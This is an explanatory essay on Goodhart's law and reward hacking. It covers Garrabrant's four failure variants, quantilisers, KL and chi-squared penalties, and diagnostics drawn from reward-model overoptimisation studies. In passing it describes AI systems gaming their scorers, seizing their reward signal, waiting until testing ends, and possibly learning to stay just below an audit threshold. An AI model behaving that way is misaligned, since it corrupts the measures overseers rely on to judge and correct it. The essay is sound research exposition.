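# Which Properties of an Optimisation Target Help Against Regressional, Extremal, Causal and Adversarial Goodhart Failure

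## Goodhart's law and the four ways a target fails

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people optimise for it. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the usual wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in 1997. The law is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who formulated it in 1975. People now apply it to public policy, education and machine learning.

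A university admissions tutor wants students who understand mathematics. Understanding is the goal, written G, which the designer wants but usually can't measure in full. Since the tutor can't see understanding, he ranks applicants by their exam marks. The mark is the target, written M, the quantity he optimises in place of the goal. Many writers call it the proxy or the metric. When both are on the same scale, the difference M − G is the error, which here includes the effects of luck on the day, a kind examiner, or a question the candidate happened to have revised. The tutor is the optimiser, a role that an institution, a search algorithm or a trained AI system can also fill. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the optimiser favours high values of the target. The tutor applies more pressure when he picks the top scorer from a thousand applicants than when he picks the top scorer from five.

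Marks can mislead this tutor for different reasons. Some candidates were lucky, and others had teachers who taught to the test. Radix UK's *Big data* uses teaching to the test to explain why exam results tend to improve over time. The usual wording of Goodhart's law covers both cases without distinguishing them.

### Where the law and its four variants come from

*Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart's own account of the law's origin, describes how central banks began to use monetary targets in the early 1970s, choosing a measure of the money supply that they hoped to manage in order to control inflation. Each country tended to pick the measure that had so far shown the most stable relationship with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the worst breakdowns were in the measures the banks had chosen. Goodhart remarked at a conference in Sydney that a statistical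 regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". He meant it as a semi-joke based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, lists his paper in its research bibliography as the first reference to the law.

Goodhart's law does not explain why the regularity collapses. Scott Garrabrant (2017), in *Goodhart Taxonomy*, proposed that there are at least four mechanisms: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, gave them more formal models and split some of them further. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) still cites the division as part of the standard background on AI systems that exploit their scoring.

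### Regressional failure

In regressional Goodhart, an optimiser that selects for the target also selects for the target's error. A simple model is M = G + X, where M is the target, G is the true goal and X is random noise. A candidate with a very high M probably has a high G, but probably a high X as well, so G will predictably fall short of M.

Suppose, for illustration, that understanding and luck vary independently, each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 marks. Then half of any candidate's lead over the average score is expected to be luck. The best of five applicants will score about 16 marks above average, 8 of them due to luck. The best of a thousand will score about 46 above average, 23 of them due to luck. The extra selection pressure therefore nearly triples the tutor's overestimate, though it also gets him a much better student.

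Garrabrant's example is height as a measure of basketball skill. Height helps, but by his account the best player of the day stood only 6'3" (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably not be as good. Garrabrant calls this variant the hardest of the four to avoid, since it appears whenever target and goal are not exactly the same, but also by far the most benign. However, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that noise alone can make M and G negatively related among the top scorers if extreme errors are common enough.

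### Extremal failure

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches states where the relation that people saw between target and goal no longer holds. A basketball scout who simply wanted the tallest man alive would have picked Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8'11" (2.72 m). Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet, so he would have struggled to play basketball at all.

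Manheim and Garrabrant model this as a change in the relation, where G = M + x when M is at or below some value a, and G = M + y when M is above it. Someone who has only observed states below a may have learned the relation correctly and will still go wrong above it. They add a second case, in which the true relation never changes but people fitted too simple a formula to it. The formula omits terms that are too small to notice in the ordinary range but grow large outside it.

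Garrabrant has a more geometric model, in which M and G are positively correlated but the world permits no points outside a circle of large radius r centred on the average. We draw k points and keep the one with the highest M. At first, increasing k raises both M and G. With enough draws, though, the chosen point lies near M = r, where the circle forces G to be near zero. If the correlation is 0.8 and the two quantities have equal spread, G stops rising at roughly M = 0.78r. Beyond that, every further gain in M lowers G, because the boundary now determines which point is chosen and the correlation no longer matters.

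Removing the circle from this model eliminates extremal failure but not regressional failure, which is how Garrabrant tells the two apart. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) compare the distinction to the difference between interpolating within data and extrapolating beyond them. They find extremal failure more alarming because it may not show up under weak optimisation. A strong correlation in the existing data offers little reassurance either, because so few natural cases have extreme values of M that all of them could be bad without weakening the correlation much.

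### Causal failure

In the third basketball example, height is now the goal and skill is the target. Someone who wants to be taller notices that good players tend to be tall, so he starts practising basketball. Practising improves his skill without making him taller.

In causal Goodhart, acting to raise the target M fails to raise the goal G because the action bypasses or breaks the causal link between them. In the simple model, M and G are correlated either because G causes M or because a third factor causes both. In either case, an action that raises M directly leaves G unchanged. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of carrying an umbrella to make it rain.

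Causal Goodhart failure, unlike the other three kinds, requires an intervention. A person chosen at random from the skilled players will probably be tall, so the correlation between skill and height is useful for selection. It fails only when someone tries to increase height by increasing skill. Garrabrant uses this difference as a test. If one samples a world in which the target is high, rather than intervening to make it high, causal failure disappears but the other three remain.

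Manheim and Garrabrant define causal Goodhart failure a little more broadly, and distinguish three cases by which variable the intervention sets. On their account, the failure can occur even when nobody has misunderstood anything. For example, a builder may use an accurate model of wind speeds to decide where to put windmills, and the windmills can then change the wind enough to make the model inaccurate.

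### Adversarial failure

In adversarial Goodhart, another agent with different goals responds to the target M and destroys its relation to the goal G. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. In Garrabrant's model, the agent has its own goal, W, which competes with G for the same resources, such as a contract or a place on the team. Once the agent knows that someone selects on M, it has a reason to make high M coincide with high W, and high M then stops coinciding with high G.

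Adversarial Goodhart failure is the closest of the four to what happened to the central banks, and Garrabrant calls it the primary mechanism behind the original law. The first-person account in *Goodhart's law* supports this view by describing the law as containing the core of the Lucas critique, an argument in economics that people change their behaviour when the authorities change how they control it. *Goodhart's Law and Machine Learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023) models the law with agents who manipulate the inputs to a prediction at a cost to themselves.

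Whether a failure is causal or adversarial depends on who is optimising. Manheim and Garrabrant imagine a teacher who alters test scores. If the teacher is the one optimising, the failure is causal, since he has changed the scores without affecting learning. If an education authority is optimising and the teacher is responding to it, the same act is adversarial. The adversary doesn't have to be a person. Demski and Garrabrant argue that a search through a large enough space of plans or programs is bound to find some that carry out adversarial strategies, and that any adversary has reason to wait until testing is over.

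### How the variants overlap

Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and the models show why. Regressional error occurs whenever M and G differ. Adversaries do damage through the other mechanisms, which is partly how Manheim and Garrabrant sort their adversarial subtypes. Extreme values are especially useful to adversaries because a few unusual states are easier to manipulate than all of them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest a rough order in which the failures appear as optimisation grows stronger, first regressional, then causal, then extremal, then adversarial. They warn against assuming that solving some of these failures defeats Goodhart's law.

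The boundaries between the four types are not sharp. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of AI systems trained against a learned score, treats causal failure as a generalisation of regressional failure. Demski and Garrabrant themselves are unsure whether an AI system that seizes control of its own reward signal is an extremal failure, a causal failure or a fifth type. Authors also use the labels differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) applies "regressional" to a correlation that weakens under optimisation pressure. Its example is a coding agent that is told to make a program fast and does so, but produces code that nobody can maintain. That looks closer to extremal failure on Garrabrant's definitions, so readers may need to check what a given author means by "regressional".

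### Objections to the division

Critics have also asked whether regressional Goodhart is Goodhart's law at all. Suppose seven-footers are better basketball players on average than shorter men, and none of the other three failures is present. A scout who selects by height will still miss the best player. But height was an imperfect guide before he selected on it and is no worse afterwards, so it hasn't ceased to be a good measure and no statistical regularity has collapsed.

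Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one in which optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. In their regressional model, the proxy M is the goal G plus normal noise. It is hard to find a collapse in this model, because the relationship between M and G is the same among the top scorers as everywhere else. They concede in a footnote that their categories do not match what the people who first proposed such laws were discussing.

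The opposite complaint about the adversarial class is that it is too broad. An executive whose bonus depends on reported earnings may falsify the accounts, or may report honestly but sacrifice next year's profits to raise this year's. Both count as adversarial Goodhart, though the first corrupts the measurement and the second changes the business. The scheme as a whole is also untidy. Three of the variants are defined in terms of statistics and causes, and the fourth in terms of agents, which makes it very hard to show that the four are mutually exclusive or that they cover everything. Garrabrant, who wrote of "at least four" variants, never claimed that they cover everything. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Manheim and Garrabrant with separating cases but says that they did not fully formalise the problem. *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness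 Distributions* offers a rival scheme.

These faults matter less to somebody choosing a target than to a historian of the term. The tutor who overrates his best applicant by 23 marks has a problem whether or not Goodhart would have called it an example of his law. The division is useful because it ties each kind of failure to a different fact. Regressional failure depends on the error in the target, extremal failure on whether the target's relation to the goal holds outside the observed range, causal failure on how the target and the goal are causally connected, and adversarial failure on who else stands to gain from a high score. A target can be sound in one of these respects and very poor in another. For example, a way of catching recruits who lie about their height won't necessarily help with Wadlow, whose height was genuine.

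People who call a metric "resistant to Goodhart's law" imply that resistance is a single quality that a target can have more or less of. Whether it is depends on which features of a target help against which failure, and whether a feature that helps against one failure can make another worse.

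## Telling a property of the target from a limit on the optimiser

A target can look resistant to Goodhart's law mainly because the optimiser is limited. The admissions tutor rarely goes badly wrong when he ranks five applicants by exam marks, partly because he has only five to choose from. To tell whether the mark itself is resistant, one has to separate its effect from that of the tutor's weak selection.

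To apply what we will call the exchange test, we write down the goal G, the target M and the optimiser separately. We then imagine giving the same target to an exact maximiser, which finds the option with the highest M however rare or strange that option is. Any protection that remains after this exchange is a target property, and any that disappears was an optimiser constraint, meaning a limit on how the original optimiser pursued the target.

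### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 possible actions. For 999 of them, the target equals the goal, with values spread evenly from 0 to 10. The remaining action has a target value of 100 and a goal value of −100. Choosing uniformly at random gives an average goal value of about 4.9. An exact maximiser of the target always picks the bad action and gets a goal value of −100.

An optimiser could instead rank the actions by M and draw one at random from the top tenth. The bad action is among those hundred, so the optimiser picks it in about one draw in 100. The other 99 draws are worth about 9.5 each, so the overall average is about 8.4. This is much better than either the blind choice or the maximiser, but the improvement comes entirely from the random draw. The target is unchanged and still ranks the worst action first, so a maximiser would still choose that action.

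If the designer instead found the error and corrected that one score from 100 to −100, the exact maximiser would choose an action worth 10.

### Quantilisation

The optimiser that draws from the top tenth is a quantiliser, which Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed in *Quantilizers* (2016). MIRI's announcement, *New paper* (2015), gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantiliser needs a base distribution, which is a range of actions with probabilities that the designer trusts to be fairly safe on average. This could be the behaviour of human demonstrators. The quantiliser ranks these actions by the target and draws from the top fraction q. At q = 1 it imitates the base distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a maximiser over the actions in that distribution.

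A quantiliser can't choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Its expected cost therefore can't exceed 1/q times the base distribution's expected cost, or ten times for a quantiliser with q = 0.1, the case that MIRI uses. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's guarantee in a form that, in the notation used here, becomes

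average G ≥ average M − k/q,

where both averages are over the quantiliser's choices and k is the most by which the target overstates the goal on average under the base distribution.

In the worked example, the target overstates one action in 1,000 by 200, so k is 0.2. With q = 0.1, the average target value is 10.4 and the formula gives an average goal value of 10.4 − 2 = 8.4. The bound is exact here because all the error lies in the top tenth. With q = 0.01, the average target value rises to 19.0, but the average goal value falls to 19.0 − 20, or about −1. A designer who looked only at the target would think reducing q had nearly doubled performance.

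In this formula, k describes the target and q describes the optimiser. The guarantee depends on both, and for any k above zero, however small, it becomes useless as q approaches zero.

Taylor also proved that no strategy has a better guaranteed result than the best quantiliser if the designer knows only that the target never understates the goal and that its average overstatement under the base distribution is at most k. Carey shows that this result depends heavily on the first condition. If the target can understate the goal without limit but overstate it only by a fixed amount, either plain maximising or plain imitation has the best guarantee. If the error has no limit in either direction, only imitation has a guarantee.

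Carey tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with deliberately poor targets. In one, a car had to reach a finish line but earned points for being far to the right, and the maximiser stayed on the right-hand hill. In another, a hopping robot earned points for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. The third was a pinball game in which a player can score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilisers did better on the intended goal than the maximiser in all three tasks. The strictest quantiliser, with q = 0.01, also clearly beat plain imitation of human players in the hopping task, but quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. The abstract's claim that quantilisation "outperforms baselines on these tasks" is therefore too generous.

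### Early stopping and satisficing

Another way to limit an optimiser is to halt it before the goal starts to fall. Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* gives a toy model that shows why this can work. The goal is the sum of two good things, happiness x and beauty y, and limited resources mean that 2^x + 2^y can't exceed 20. The target is happiness alone. Starting from x = 3 and y = 3, an optimiser can raise x to about 3.58 without giving up any beauty, and the goal rises from 6 to 6.58. By then it has used up the spare resources, and each further gain in happiness reduces beauty by a larger amount. An exact maximiser ends with no beauty and a goal value of about 4.25.

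In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) looked for this rise and fall in programs that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward. They generated many small artificial environments, such as grids and random networks of states, paired each goal with targets at various distances from it, and increased the optimisation pressure step by step. Performance on the goal rose and then fell in 19.3% of the experiments.

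The explanation is geometric. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and it can be represented by how often it takes each action in each state. Represented this way, the possible policies fill a solid with flat faces, and the target and the goal are each a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the target's direction until it reaches a face, and then along the face. Moving along the face still raises the target, though more slowly, and it may lead away from the goal.

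This gives a stopping rule. Let θ be the largest angle the designer thinks could separate the target's direction from the goal's. Training should stop when the gain in target per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the target's reward vector. Below that threshold, the next step would reduce reward under at least one possible goal within angle θ of the target.

The rule prevented every fall in the experiments, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. The rule stops when going further would reduce the reward under even one possible goal, even if it would still increase the reward under most of the others. It also depends on θ being right. If the true angle is larger, the result can in the worst case be as bad as with no rule.

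Neth discusses a less formal version, which he calls "chill optimization", where people stop when they notice things getting worse. This requires no θ, but somebody has to be able to tell whether the goal is rising or falling. Neth points out that the damage may come late or be caused by something other than the optimiser.

Early stopping fails the exchange test because an exact maximiser doesn't stop early. By contrast, Karwowski and colleagues find that a small angle between target and goal makes a fall in performance on the goal less likely, and that advantage comes from the target.

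Satisficing means accepting any option that is good enough. With a threshold of 9 in the worked example, 101 actions are good enough, including the bad one. A satisficer that searches in random order and takes the first acceptable action will pick the bad one about once in 101 tries. But the threshold doesn't exclude the highest-scoring actions, so a maximiser meets it too. The protection comes from the random search order, which satisficing doesn't require. It is therefore weaker than the protection from a quantiliser, which has to randomise.

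### Garrabrant's remedies

Lists of remedies for Goodhart's law tend to mix target properties with optimiser constraints, and Garrabrant's list in *Goodhart Taxonomy* does too. His main remedy for regressional failure is to choose a target that correlates more tightly with the goal. This changes M, and it helps a maximiser as much as any other optimiser. When regressional failure is the only kind present, he still advises picking the option with the highest target value.

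For extremal failure he recommends quantilisation and regularisation. Regularisation usually means adding a penalty that discourages extreme solutions. More generally, he suggests choosing an option with a high target value, but not one so high that it leads to drastically unfamiliar situations. None of this changes M, and the list does not describe a target that is safe at the extremes.

One causal remedy restricts the optimiser to choosing between existing options by their target values, without acting to raise those values, while another guides the choice of target by checking that it really causes the goal. Against adversaries, Garrabrant suggests keeping the target secret, which changes what other people know but not M or the strength of selection. His other suggestion, which he stresses is not a good plan, is to choose a very simple target and optimise it so hard that adversaries have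 no room to interfere. This requires more optimisation pressure, whereas his extremal remedies require less, and he concedes that extremal failure would still be fatal.

### Penalties written into the objective

The exchange test is harder to apply when the designer writes a limit into the formula that the optimiser maximises. This is standard practice in training chatbots. Developers train a reward model on human judgements of quality, then train the chatbot to maximise

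average reward − β × KL divergence.

The KL divergence measures how far the chatbot's distribution of answers has moved from that of a reference model, usually the chatbot's starting version, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), includes the penalty in the objective but describes it as a constraint. A comment on *Explained simply quantilizers* counts it as a term in the reward.

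Both descriptions are defensible, depending on whether M scores outcomes or whole policies. A reward model scores a single answer, which has no KL divergence because the divergence depends on the probabilities that the chatbot gives to all its possible answers. Two chatbots could give the same user the same answer and still incur different penalties. So if M scores outcomes, the penalty can't be part of M and has to count as a limit on the optimiser. If M scores whole policies, the penalty can be part of it, and an exact maximiser over policies will take it into account.

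Defining targets over policies makes the exchange test too easy to pass, because a designer can write almost any constraint into the target. For example, a quantiliser exactly maximises the average target among all policies that choose no action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution. Writing that limit into the target as an infinite penalty makes quantilisation a property of the target. Karwowski and colleagues prove something similar for their cautious policy, which has the best worst case over all goals within the angle θ. It exactly maximises the target minus a penalty on the part of the policy's behaviour that doesn't point in the target's direction.

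It is therefore safer for an assessment to define M over outcomes, including the history that led to them, and to list any penalty on policies separately. This is a convention, and others may reasonably prefer a different one, but it matches how people reuse targets. A team that borrows a reward model gets the scores, but may not get the β or the reference model that kept the original policy from over-optimising them.

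Even a penalty that survives the exchange may not help. In the worked example, the policy that exactly maximises the penalised objective gives each action a probability proportional to e^(M/β). With β = 10 it picks the bad action 93% of the time, and with β = 20 about 10% of the time. With β = 50 it picks the bad action in fewer than 1% of cases, but by then it hardly favours good actions either, and its average goal value is about 4.5. The blind choice was worth 4.9, and no value of β beats it. The quantiliser does better because it uses only the ranking, so that a score of 100 counts for no more than a score of 11 would. (KL penalties have a more general weakness when the error is heavy-tailed, with extreme values that become rare more slowly than exponentially.)

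A different measure of distance may work better. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2025) defines reward hacking through a correlation between target and goal that holds under a reference policy and breaks down under optimisation. It proposes penalising the chi-squared (χ²) divergence between how often the new policy and the reference policy take each action in each state, instead of the usual KL divergence between their action probabilities.

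Under the chi-squared form, a new policy that raises the average target by d changes the average goal by at least ρd − √((1 − ρ²)χ²), where ρ is the correlation between target and goal under the reference policy, and both are measured in standard deviations under that policy. As in the quantiliser's bound, one quantity (ρ) describes the target and another (χ²) describes how far the optimiser has moved. The guarantee is useful only if ρ is reasonably high. In the worked example, with blind choice as the reference policy, the single bad action is extreme enough to make ρ about −0.09, so the bound is negative however much the average target rises.

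### Side effects and bounded utility

Penalties on side effects are usually easier to classify. If the designer of the stock-trading system subtracts the measured damage to the market from its profits, every optimiser faces the new target, including an exact maximiser. How good the new target is then depends on how well it measures the damage. The same applies if the penalty compares the outcome with what would have happened if the system had done nothing, since replacing the system with a stronger one doesn't change that baseline. A penalty for departing from the system's own earlier behaviour belongs with the KL penalty, because its baseline changes with the system.

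Bounding a utility function changes the target, but it may not change what a maximiser does. Neth considers passing a utility function through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that maps every value to between 0 and 1, and notes that the best state remains the best. He is discussing the goal, but the same reasoning applies to a target. In the worked example, the action that scored 100 still has the highest score after the sigmoid is applied.

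A flat cap on the reward does more. A comment on *When to use quantilization* proposes one as a counterpart to quantilising. If the designer caps the target at 9, the bad action ties with 100 good ones, and a maximiser that breaks ties at random averages about 8.4, the same as the quantiliser. But this result depends on the tie-breaking rule, which is part of the optimiser. A maximiser that broke ties in favour of the bad action would still get −100, so the cap only partly passes the exchange test.

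Bounds matter more when outcomes are uncertain. Offered a certain 10 or a 1% chance of 2,000, a maximiser of the average target takes the gamble, which is worth 20 on average. If the target is capped at 10, the gamble is worth only 0.1 and the same maximiser takes the certain 10. Here the cap protects even when the optimiser is a maximiser. AI systems with diminishing marginal utility value each further unit of a good less. An author replying to a reader of a newsletter from Forethought, a research organisation, says such systems can still maximise expected utility, unlike quantilisers. The author adds that how to train a quantiliser is still an open problem.

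### Reusing a target under a stronger optimiser

Confusing the two kinds of protection does most damage when somebody tests a target with a weak optimiser and then uses it with a strong one. Suppose a designer tests the target in the worked example by drawing five actions at random and taking the one with the highest score. The average goal value is 7.8, compared with 4.9 for a blind choice. The bad action turns up in only about one trial in 200, so a designer who runs 100 trials has a 60% chance of never seeing it and may well conclude that the target works. If another team then draws 1,000 actions at a time from the same list, it will get the bad action in 63% of trials.

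More frequent use can do the same damage as stronger selection. The quantiliser that has a 1% chance of picking the bad action in each decision has a 63% chance of picking it at least once in 100 decisions. If the harm is permanent, an average of 8.4 per decision does not make that risk acceptable. MIRI's announcement also describes quantilisers as weak in repeated games.

A test result should therefore come with a description of the optimiser that produced it: how many candidates it chose from, how strong any penalty was and what reference policy the penalty used, when training stopped, and how many decisions the test covered. Without those details, readers can't tell whether a reward model resisted hacking because of its own properties or because a large penalty coefficient β limited the optimiser.

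Some developers also retrain the target while the optimiser is learning. Wang and colleagues trace reward hacking to three forces: developers compress complicated human values into a simple score, training then searches hard for high scores, and the evaluator and the AI system adapt to each other and may come to share blind spots. The first two fit the division between target and optimiser. With the third, exchanging the optimiser would also have changed the target. The assessor can still freeze M at a given date and apply the exchange test to that version, but the result won't apply to the next version.

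## Finding out which kind of failure threatens

Suppose the admissions tutor finds that the students he admitted on high marks understand less mathematics than he expected. A second exam paper of the same kind will help him if the cause is luck, but not if it is coaching aimed at the exam. Four questions can narrow down the cause. He can start with records he already has, and run experiments only if the records leave the cause unclear.

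### Does a second measure fall short by a steady fraction?

The tutor could ask a colleague who hasn't seen the marks to interview a sample of applicants. If the marks contain ordinary luck, high scorers will do less well in the interview than their marks suggest, by a steady fraction of their lead over the average. In the earlier illustration, luck made up half of any lead, so if both measures use the same scale, applicants 20 marks above average should come out about 10 above average in the interview, and those 40 above about 20. This pattern points to regressional failure. If the missing fraction grows among the top scorers, ordinary luck isn't the whole explanation.

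*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a target that equals the goal plus a constant. Selecting harder on this target does no damage because the ranking stays correct, as it does when an exam gives everybody ten extra marks.

The second measure must not share the target's errors. In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) trained a language model on yes-or-no legal questions but rewarded it only for citations, legal jargon and length. They also built a diagnostic score from the same three features. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, and the score could no longer separate right answers from wrong ones.

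### Does the goal rise and then fall as pressure grows?

To answer this, the tutor needs to compare several levels of selection pressure. He could draw groups of 5, 50 and 500 from past applicants, pick the applicant with the top mark in each group, and look up how those students did in their degrees. The equivalent for a language model is best-of-n selection, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. If performance on the goal improves up to some n and then gets worse, the most likely cause is extremal failure.

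Heavy-tailed error can also have the same effect, as in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. Measuring again can help identify the cause. A candidate who got an extreme mark through luck will probably score lower when he resits, whereas Robert Wadlow would have been just as tall at a second measurement. A reward model usually gives the same answer the same score every time, so the nearest equivalent is to train another reward model on different judgements.

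### Does the relation survive when someone produces the high scores?

The tutor could choose some applicants at random, coach them, and see whether their interviews improve along with their marks. If high marks predicted understanding among uncoached applicants, but coaching raises marks without improving understanding, the failure is causal. He should keep the coached marks within the range he already knows, because otherwise an extremal failure could give the same result.

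David Manheim argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that even randomised trials reveal causal structure poorly unless they test every combination of factors. For example, coaching might improve understanding only for applicants who also have a good textbook.

With written answers, an experimenter can intervene by editing. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small language models against reward models and used two stronger reward models to represent true quality. They then removed one feature at a time from the finished answers, leaving the rest unchanged, and rescored them. In one pairing of language model and reward model, formatting accounted for 35% of the extra reward that true quality didn't match, but for none of it when they instead used best-of-n to select answers from the untrained model.

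Causal failure would produce that contrast, but extremal failure might too. Training moved the model much further from its starting behaviour than selection did, so the formatting may also have become more extreme than it did under selection. The edits are better evidence because they change one feature of the same answer.

### Does the relation change once others learn the target?

To find out whether adversarial failure threatens, the tutor needs to compare how marks related to understanding before and after schools learned that he selects on them. Comparing one year with another is weak evidence, because the syllabus may also have changed. He would learn more by telling only some schools that he selects on marks and comparing them with the rest.

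If the target has a threshold, he can also look for crowding next to it. Economists find taxpayers bunched at the points where tax rates change. Wang, Du and colleagues applied this test to training. In one condition, they checked an answer against the stronger reward models whenever the training reward model gave it a much higher score than another model did, and they penalised answers whose reward far exceeded their quality. They found 3.7% more answers just below the threshold for a check than a smooth curve predicted, compared with 0.1% more under random checks, which have no threshold to avoid. The 95% interval for the difference (−0.2% to 7.6%) includes zero, so this is at most a first hint that the model learned to stay below the threshold.

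### How Gao, Schulman and Hilton read the variants off a curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* is the main past attempt to find the variants in data. They wanted to measure the goal at every level of pressure, but collecting that many human judgements would have cost too much. They therefore replaced human judgement with a fixed reward model of 6 billion parameters, the "gold model", and used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They treated the proxy's score as the target and the gold model's score as the goal.

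They optimised each proxy in two ways, by best-of-n selection and by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They measured how far the answers had moved as d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. With the gold score set to 0 at the start, these curves fitted it:

best-of-n: gold score = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: gold score = d(α − β log d)

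The gold score rises faster at first when α is larger and stops rising sooner when β is larger. Under the best-of-n formula, it peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at twice that distance. Doubling d takes four times the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n and grows very slowly with n. So if the score peaked at n = 19, under the formula it would return to its starting level at about n = 8,000.

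Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, so they made their prediction for the larger values in advance. β shrank smoothly as the proxy got larger. A larger language model didn't over-optimise more than a smaller one, though the study compared only two sizes.

They then matched the terms to the variants. Independent, normally distributed noise slows the goal's rise but, as with the tutor's marks, doesn't reverse it. The proxy score rose roughly in proportion to d, so they interpreted the difference between its slope and α as regressional failure. They attributed the fall, and so most of β, to extremal failure, in which the optimised answers fall outside the range of the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may have been trained only on cases where longer answers were better, and so keep rewarding length after it stops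 helping.

They expected causal failure to look like regressional failure. Suppose informative answers tend to be long, and the proxy has learned to reward length. Optimisation then lengthens the answers, and part of the gain in the proxy score comes from words that add nothing. The gold score rises less than the proxy score from the start, just as it would with noise. A curve of the two scores alone can't show whether the gap comes from noise or from a feature with no effect on quality.

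They left out adversarial failure because they thought their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately, and they warned that the trends might break down once models could. That reason is weaker today, since some current systems do manipulate their scorers.

The curves are good evidence of how the gold score behaved in this setting. The evidence for matching each term to a variant is much weaker, because no experiment removed one mechanism to see which term shrank. Gao and colleagues also report that a straight line fitted the best-of-n proxy scores poorly, so the difference in slopes is a rough measure at best. They acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could have caused the fall.

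Their formula for reinforcement learning suggests a test. If developers retrain the proxy on fresh judgements so that the run has k equal stages, the formula adds βd log k to the final gold score and does not change the α term. Fresh judgements should therefore reduce the fall but not the steady shortfall, assuming that α and β stay the same after each retraining. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi later found that repeated rounds reduce over-optimisation, with diminishing gains, according to Wang, Du and colleagues.

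### What later studies found

The same rise and fall also occurs without a gold reward model. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applied best-of-n selection to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers. Under several reward models, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew. Accuracy is the goal itself here, so an error in a stand-in for the goal can't explain the fall.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, found the same pattern when a language model graded medical answers against a list of criteria. They trained a model against the weaker of two judges and, every 20 steps, had both judges grade its answers to a separate set of questions. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the weaker judge's score climbed to 72%.

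They don't interpret the size of the gap between the two judges, since one may simply be more lenient. Instead, they look for one curve falling while the other rises, which fixed leniency can't cause. An error in the stronger judge that changed as the model changed could still mislead them. They checked individual criteria and found that almost all of the weaker judge's errors were cases where it gave credit and the stronger judge didn't. Late in training, the answers also filled up with headers and placeholder lists.

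In experiments by Wang, Du and colleagues, the gold score mostly levelled off instead of falling. They attribute this to the KL penalty, which limited how far the model could move. When they loosened the penalty, the losses in gold score grew. A flat curve may therefore result from a limit on the optimiser rather than a sound target.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four ways the average goal value can change as n grows under best-of-n: steady gain, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline. They state that it changes direction at most once for any goal that is bounded and never negative, but those conditions aren't enough. Rank the answers by target score, and suppose that the bottom half are worth 0, the next 40% are worth 10, the next 9% are worth 0 and the top 1% are worth 10. The average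 goal value rises from 4.1 for a single draw to 6.3 at n = 3, falls to 2.9 at n = 25 and rises again to 9.9 at n = 500. The claim does hold for best-of-n if the goal changes direction at most once as the target score rises, but a designer who can't measure the goal at high scores can't check that.

### Measures of divergence

Several authors have tried to reduce the two curves to one number. Wang, Du and colleagues use a capture index, which is 1 minus the ratio of the gain in gold score to the gain in target score. It is 0 when all the gain in target score is real, 1 when none of it is, and above 1 when the gold score has fallen. In one run it rose from 0.07 at step 50 to 0.39 at step 600.

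The level of this index depends on the units. The tutor's best applicant gains half as much understanding as marks, so in marks the index is 0.5. If he expresses both quantities in standard deviations, as Wang, Du and colleagues do, the index for the same applicant is 0.29. In either unit, the index is the same for the best of five applicants as for the best of a thousand. Ordinary regressional failure should therefore produce a steady index, and a rising one suggests that something else is also contributing.

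Sahoo and Shenk's Goodhart Divergence Metric is the correlation between target and true reward over a moving window of recent answers. They say a healthy target gives a value near 1, and a drift towards 0 or below is a warning. In their run, the metric ended at −0.020.

This metric has two weaknesses. First, correlation falls whenever scores bunch together, even if the target is as informative as before. Marks and understanding have a correlation of 0.71 among all the tutor's applicants but only 0.38 among the top tenth by marks, although each extra mark still predicts the same extra understanding. Second, the metric stayed near 0 throughout their run. A target built from citations, jargon and length may never have tracked correctness, in which case optimisation had no relation to destroy.

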